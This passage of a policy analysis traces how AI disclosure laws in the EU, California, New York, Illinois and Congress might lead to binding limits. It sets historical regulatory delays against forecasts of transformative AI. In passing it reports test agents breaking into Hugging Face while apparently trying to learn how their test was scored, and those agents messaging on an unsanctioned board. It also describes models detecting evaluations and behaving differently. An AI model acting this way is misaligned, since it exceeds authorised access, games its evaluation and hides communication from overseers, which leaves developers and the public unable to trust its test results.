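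The EU AI Act sets a binding limit because it requires developers to mitigate serious risks. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety plan it published, but a developer that follows its plan can still break the EU act if the plan leaves a serious risk in place. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

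But the limit is loose, because the act does not define how much risk is acceptable, and a voluntary code of practice for these companies relies heavily on safety frameworks that they write themselves. Much depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "mitigate", which it has had little time to show. The duties began in August 2025, the power to fine developers followed in August 2026, and models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

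The EU therefore had no interval between disclosure and limits, as when it regulated conflict minerals. However, National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed some of these limits, the act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

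This is the best candidate so far for a focusing event in AI, and several laws and bills came soon after it. Most of them had begun earlier:

- Illinois legislators passed SB 315 on 29 May, and Pritzker signed it five days before the attack.
- California's Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 in April 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). It held a hearing on AB 1405 on 1 July 2025, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records.
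- Members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on the largest models, on 23 July, one week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. But they had taken it from a draft published on 4 June, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported.
- The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Axios reported in September.

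The breach may have made some of these measures easier to pass. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, referred to news from that week that powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the news can't have changed what the law contained, because both chambers had already approved the final text, with a final Senate vote of 37 to 0.

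None of the steps that began after the breach is a binding limit. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. In November, a group of House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the caucus plans to help assess the causes when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

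By early December, less than five months had passed since the breach. Congress took nearly eight months after Enron's bankruptcy to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the breach could still lead to a limit. So far it has led to inquiries, promises and more interest in disclosure.

The OpenAI incident also exposed a gap in incident reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours in ordinary cases. But California legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of such incidents, limiting some categories to events that cause actual harm. A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage would have to be reported only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents exchanged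 messages on a board that the company had not sanctioned, but whether this counts as deception under the law is debatable. The most prominent AI incident of the year may therefore not have been reportable in California.

The public won't see individual reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, but only from January 2027, so they cannot have influenced any law adopted in 2026. Incident reporting is not much more developed in other countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

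### Attempts to override the states

Since January 2025, every US duty on frontier AI developers has come from a state, which makes preemption more important than usual. A federal law that stopped states from going further would leave any stricter rules to Congress.

The broadest attempt to block state AI laws, a ten-year ban in a budget bill, failed on 1 July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

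None of these steps repeals a state law by itself, but the pressure may have worked in two states. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. In May 2026, two years after passing the act and before it took effect or any court had ruled, Colorado replaced this binding limit with a disclosure law based on notices to consumers. The new law lacks many of the old one's safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

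In Utah, the administration helped stop a bill that consisted mostly of disclosure requirements. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in 2027. Illinois enacted its stricter law despite the administration's opposition.

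### Congress after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill most likely to change this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill would mainly require developers of the largest models to publish details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. These are disclosure and verification duties, but the bill may also contain the beginnings of a limit. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that sponsored SB 813 and promotes independent verification, says the bill would hold companies to a standard of "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", which implies that the bill reserves official intervention for emergencies.

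In September its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a floor vote in December. The elections on 3 November changed the politics. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

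Two weeks later Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic author, published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits from companies that use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The reported additions all involve disclosure or verification, though states would remain free to adopt limits.

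The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's 2024 act. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that a group funded partly by Anthropic spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. A rival group that wants lighter rules backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, many of them in safe seats. It also spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a June primary.

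A Democratic Congress can hold hearings and demand documents right away, but passing a limit on AI is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites a Washington Post report that Democrats will probably investigate the industry before they regulate it. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders outside Congress, has proposed a limit that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

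States may act sooner, since Democrats gained full control of six more of them. Voters also approved more than 30 local measures restricting data centres. These limits are binding, and no disclosure regime for AI models preceded them. But they restrict whether and where companies can build data centres, so a developer can train the same model elsewhere.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Type |
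|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Disclosure |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | Limit and verification |
| AI Act, most capable models (EU, 2024) | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Disclosure and a loosely defined limit |
| AI Act (Colorado, 2024) | Replaced in May 2026 by a notice law | Limit, replaced by disclosure |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, with penalties for breaking one's own framework |
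| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Audits from January 2028 | Disclosure and verification |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Verifier criteria due by January 2028 | Rules for auditors, with no duty to be audited |
| White House accord (US, 2026) | Signed | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (US, 2026) | In committee, under revision | Mostly disclosure and verification |

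## What the historical intervals imply if transformative AI arrives within years

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work range from 2027 to the end of the century. At their historical pace, almost none of the disclosure regimes would have led to a binding limit by the earliest forecast dates, but most would have by 2050.

### What the forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. One milestone the group forecasts is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

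*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled coding speed, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean coding at 20 times unaided speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, which probably overstate the gain, imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

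Forecast timelines became much shorter in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

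There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4 percent, and the forecast could shift back. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

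Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected.

Other forecasts are later. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an expert panel surveyed in April and May gave a median 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050. To meet the institute's standard,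 AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both sets of figures predate METR's November report.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as who answers it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In late 2024, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, their date for even odds was 2098.

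| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
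| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Forecasters' recent track records are some evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050.

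### Setting the intervals against the forecasts

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. By mid-2028, two years and nine months will have passed, and only two of the 18 historical regimes, those on mortgage lending and the ozone layer, led to a limit that quickly. By the end of 2032, about seven years and three months will have passed, and 10 or 11 of the regimes led to a limit within that time. The count is uncertain because the interval for utility holding companies, about seven years, is very close to the cut-off.

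The table repeats the count from 30 October 2023, when President Biden ordered AI companies to report to the federal government. It also adds the end of 2027 to match the newest forecast.

| AI milestone arrives | Limit adopted, counting from SB 53 | Limit enforceable, counting from SB 53 | Limit adopted, counting from October 2023 | Limit enforceable, counting from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
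| End of 2027 | 1 of 18 | 0 or 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Mid-2028 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 3 to 5 | 1 or 2 |
| End of 2032 | 10 or 11 | 6 to 9 | 12 | 7 to 10 |
| End of 2050 | 13 or 14 | 12 to 14 | 13 or 14 | 12 to 14 |

Counted from 2023, two of the intervals in the mid-2028 row, for cigarettes and IMO shipping, end within weeks of the cut-off. The 2050 figures depend partly on whether the United States ever limits the trade in conflict minerals. The intervals for drug labels, coal mines and drinking water would end after 2050, and the sale of company shares still has no limit.

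Counting from 2023 favors an early estimate, because President Trump revoked the federal order after 15 months. The table also doesn't apply to the European Union, which adopted disclosure and a loose limit at the same time.

*Full Disclosure* covers a smaller sample of nine policies. If we count their intervals from SB 53, one of the nine (11 percent) would have led to a limit by mid-2028, the same share as in the larger list. By the end of 2032, three of the nine (33 percent) would have done so, compared with 56 to 61 percent of the larger list. The choice of cases therefore matters little for someone who expects general AI in 2028, but a good deal for someone who expects it in 2032.

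The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A strict limit, or an agreement among companies to slow down, would push the dates back and leave more time for further rules.

### Disclosure alone would probably be too late

If the shortest forecasts are right, a legislature that adopts disclosure rules and then waits for limits to follow would very probably be too late. The historical intervals may even understate the wait for stricter limits, since several of the historical limits required little, such as the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising.

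A limit that comes late may still be useful, since a law adopted in 2030 could govern the models of 2031. But a delay matters more if AI systems are by then doing the research that produces their successors, because each year would bring a larger change than the last.

In 2023, after President Biden announced voluntary transparency commitments by seven AI companies, Graham also warned that public information can take "years or decades" to make products and services safer. The securities acts of 1933 and 1934 did not at first provide standardised reporting, and they left out railroads and banks. Companies can also publish information that people cannot use, and buyers may have no safer product to switch to. She advised planning for constant monitoring and frequent updates of the disclosure rules.

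Graham was describing how long disclosure takes to work, not how long a legal limit takes to follow. If AI reports take years to become complete and comparable, lawmakers who act soon will have only the first rough ones. California's first anonymised totals of safety incidents are due from January 2027, about 18 months before mid-2028. Congress took 19 months to go from the first totals of toxic releases to the 1990 law, even with a clean-air bill already on the way.

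### Disclosure as preparation for a limit

The main defence of disclosure is that governments need data, and officials who can use it, before they can set limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that led to SB 53, makes this case. It warns that if governments act before they have good evidence, their rules may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, it may be too late to prevent the harm. It proposes rules that generate evidence, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These can show whether stricter rules are necessary and help officials decide where to spend limited enforcement resources. Disclosure was limited in 2024, when an index gave 14 major developers an average score of 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce risks.

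Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco and climate research that independent assessment could have helped governments act sooner. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company described climate projections as speculative.

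These examples make a convincing case that companies should not control the evidence about their own products, but a weaker case that publishing that evidence would have brought earlier limits. Congress responded to public evidence about smoking by requiring a warning label, and climate negotiators already had the IPCC's findings when they agreed to caps that would not apply for another decade. The authors themselves call transparency necessary but insufficient.

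The historical record better fits a narrower version of their argument: disclosed data rarely prompted a limit but sometimes helped officials write one, as with the EU's carbon allowances for ships. On this view, AI disclosure is worth having even if it persuades no legislators, because some other event may suddenly create enough support to pass a limit, and officials would then need data to draft it.

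That benefit depends on having staff who can interpret the reports. Nebhnani, in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, quotes David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy as saying that SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether three state offices are equipped to evaluate what developers send them. Nebhnani wants those offices to compare the reports with independent benchmarks and order further testing where necessary. The benefit also depends on the government receiving the right information. METR's evidence on how much AI is accelerating research may be the most policy-relevant of the year, and METR obtained it through access that Mother Jones describes as at the company's discretion.

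### Few developers and frequent incidents

AI regulation might move from disclosure to limits faster than regulation did in the historical cases because there are few developers to regulate. The Toxics Release Inventory began with reports from 17,500 facilities, while the index of AI developers covered 14 companies. CFCs were also easier to limit because few companies produced them.

But CFC manufacturers expected to profit from selling substitutes. A leading AI developer has no comparable product to sell if a law stops it from releasing its best model, although it may welcome a limit that also binds its competitors. Some developers say they want rules. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a five-part proposal for AI legislation in early December. Investment companies' cooperation helped Congress pass the 1940 act, so such support matters, but companies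 also help decide how weak a law is.

The frequency of AI incidents is a less promising reason to expect fast regulation. Coal miners died in large numbers every year, yet an enforceable federal safety rule still took 42 years. People can get used to frequent harm. A single shocking event has sometimes led to regulation faster, as when the elixir deaths ended the stalemate over a drug bill. Legislators working on AI have similar drafts available, including SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act. If an AI disaster led to a limit before 2028, the disaster and the existing drafts would explain the speed better than SB 53's reports would.

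### Whether disclosure could delay limits

Disclosure may also let politicians appear to have dealt with AI. Shen and colleagues cite research on "transparency-washing", in which disclosure benefits large technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change. Nebhnani notes that California twice settled for weaker rules in 2025, with SB 53 and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. SB 243 relies mainly on notices and safety protocols, whereas a stricter bill would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to minors unless they had proved them safe.

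SB 53 is poor evidence of delay, because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047. The chatbot case is more suggestive, since the two approaches were alternatives in the same year, but showing that one prevented the other from becoming law would require evidence about the votes and the governor's intentions.

Preemption is a more serious danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that weak federal cigarette rules overrode stronger state efforts. A weak federal AI law could do the same, and a few years of delay would matter much more if transformative AI is only years away.

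### Deadlines, existing powers and defaults

Nobody knows which forecast is right, so a law has to make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or takes decades. According to thezvi, a good plan neither assumes there will be more time than 2027 allows nor fails if the crucial events come later.

Deadlines are useful but often slip. The first audits under Illinois's law are due to start in January 2028. If they slipped by ten months, as EPA's first air-toxics standard did, they would begin in November, after April, Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder. A lawsuit can enforce a missed deadline, as it did for perchlorate, but only after years of delay.

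A regulator that already has the power to act can be much faster, but perhaps still not fast enough. After the 2007 reforms, FDA took early safety actions a median of 1.8 years after a drug's approval. That is slightly longer than the time between December 2026 and mid-2028, although much of it was probably spent waiting for harm to become apparent. Power to act is also not enough if the regulator has to prove danger first, as FDA did with ephedra. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before a release.

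What happens when nobody acts may matter most. If FDA did nothing, a new drug could go on sale under the 1938 law but not under the 1962 one. An AI law could follow the 1962 approach by barring developers, from a certain date, from releasing any model above a given capability until an agency has adopted a safety standard and found that the model meets it. Developers would then have a reason to want the standard finished. A milder option is an expiry date, like the one that made Congress return to cigarette advertising in 1969.

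A default that takes effect later also gives opponents time to remove it, as happened to Colorado's AI Act and to EPA's carbon limits for existing coal plants. A strict default could also do harm if the threat is mistaken, by keeping useful models off the market just because an agency was slow.

Company safety frameworks already contain thresholds, but each company decides what happens when it crosses one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. No American law requires a particular response.

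### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI changes so quickly that a law can become outdated before it takes effect, whereas chemicals and coal dust stay much the same while lawmakers debate them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, gives the example of SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Analysts projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would therefore have stopped covering models as powerful as the ones it was written for. A limit based on data from an early AI report could become outdated in the same way.

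AI test results are also harder to trust than most safety data. A solvent's toxicity doesn't depend on whether anyone is studying it, but Bommasani and colleagues describe evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being evaluated. If models behave more safely when they detect a test, the results may understate the harm they could do in normal use, and an audit confirming that the company reported those results honestly would not catch the problem.

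Nine years passed between Volvo's introduction of the modern seat belt and the US requirement to fit belts in all new cars. Bommasani and colleagues say society has only a fraction of the time for AI that it had for cars. They add that drivers could reduce their risk by buckling up without waiting for the law, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole, and that a model can do harm outside the country that regulates its developer.

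Many of the historical limits came after disasters that left governments able to respond. Some researchers doubt that the worst AI disasters would do the same. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, said publicly in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier and reports that most people who fear such outcomes think they are more likely a few years away.
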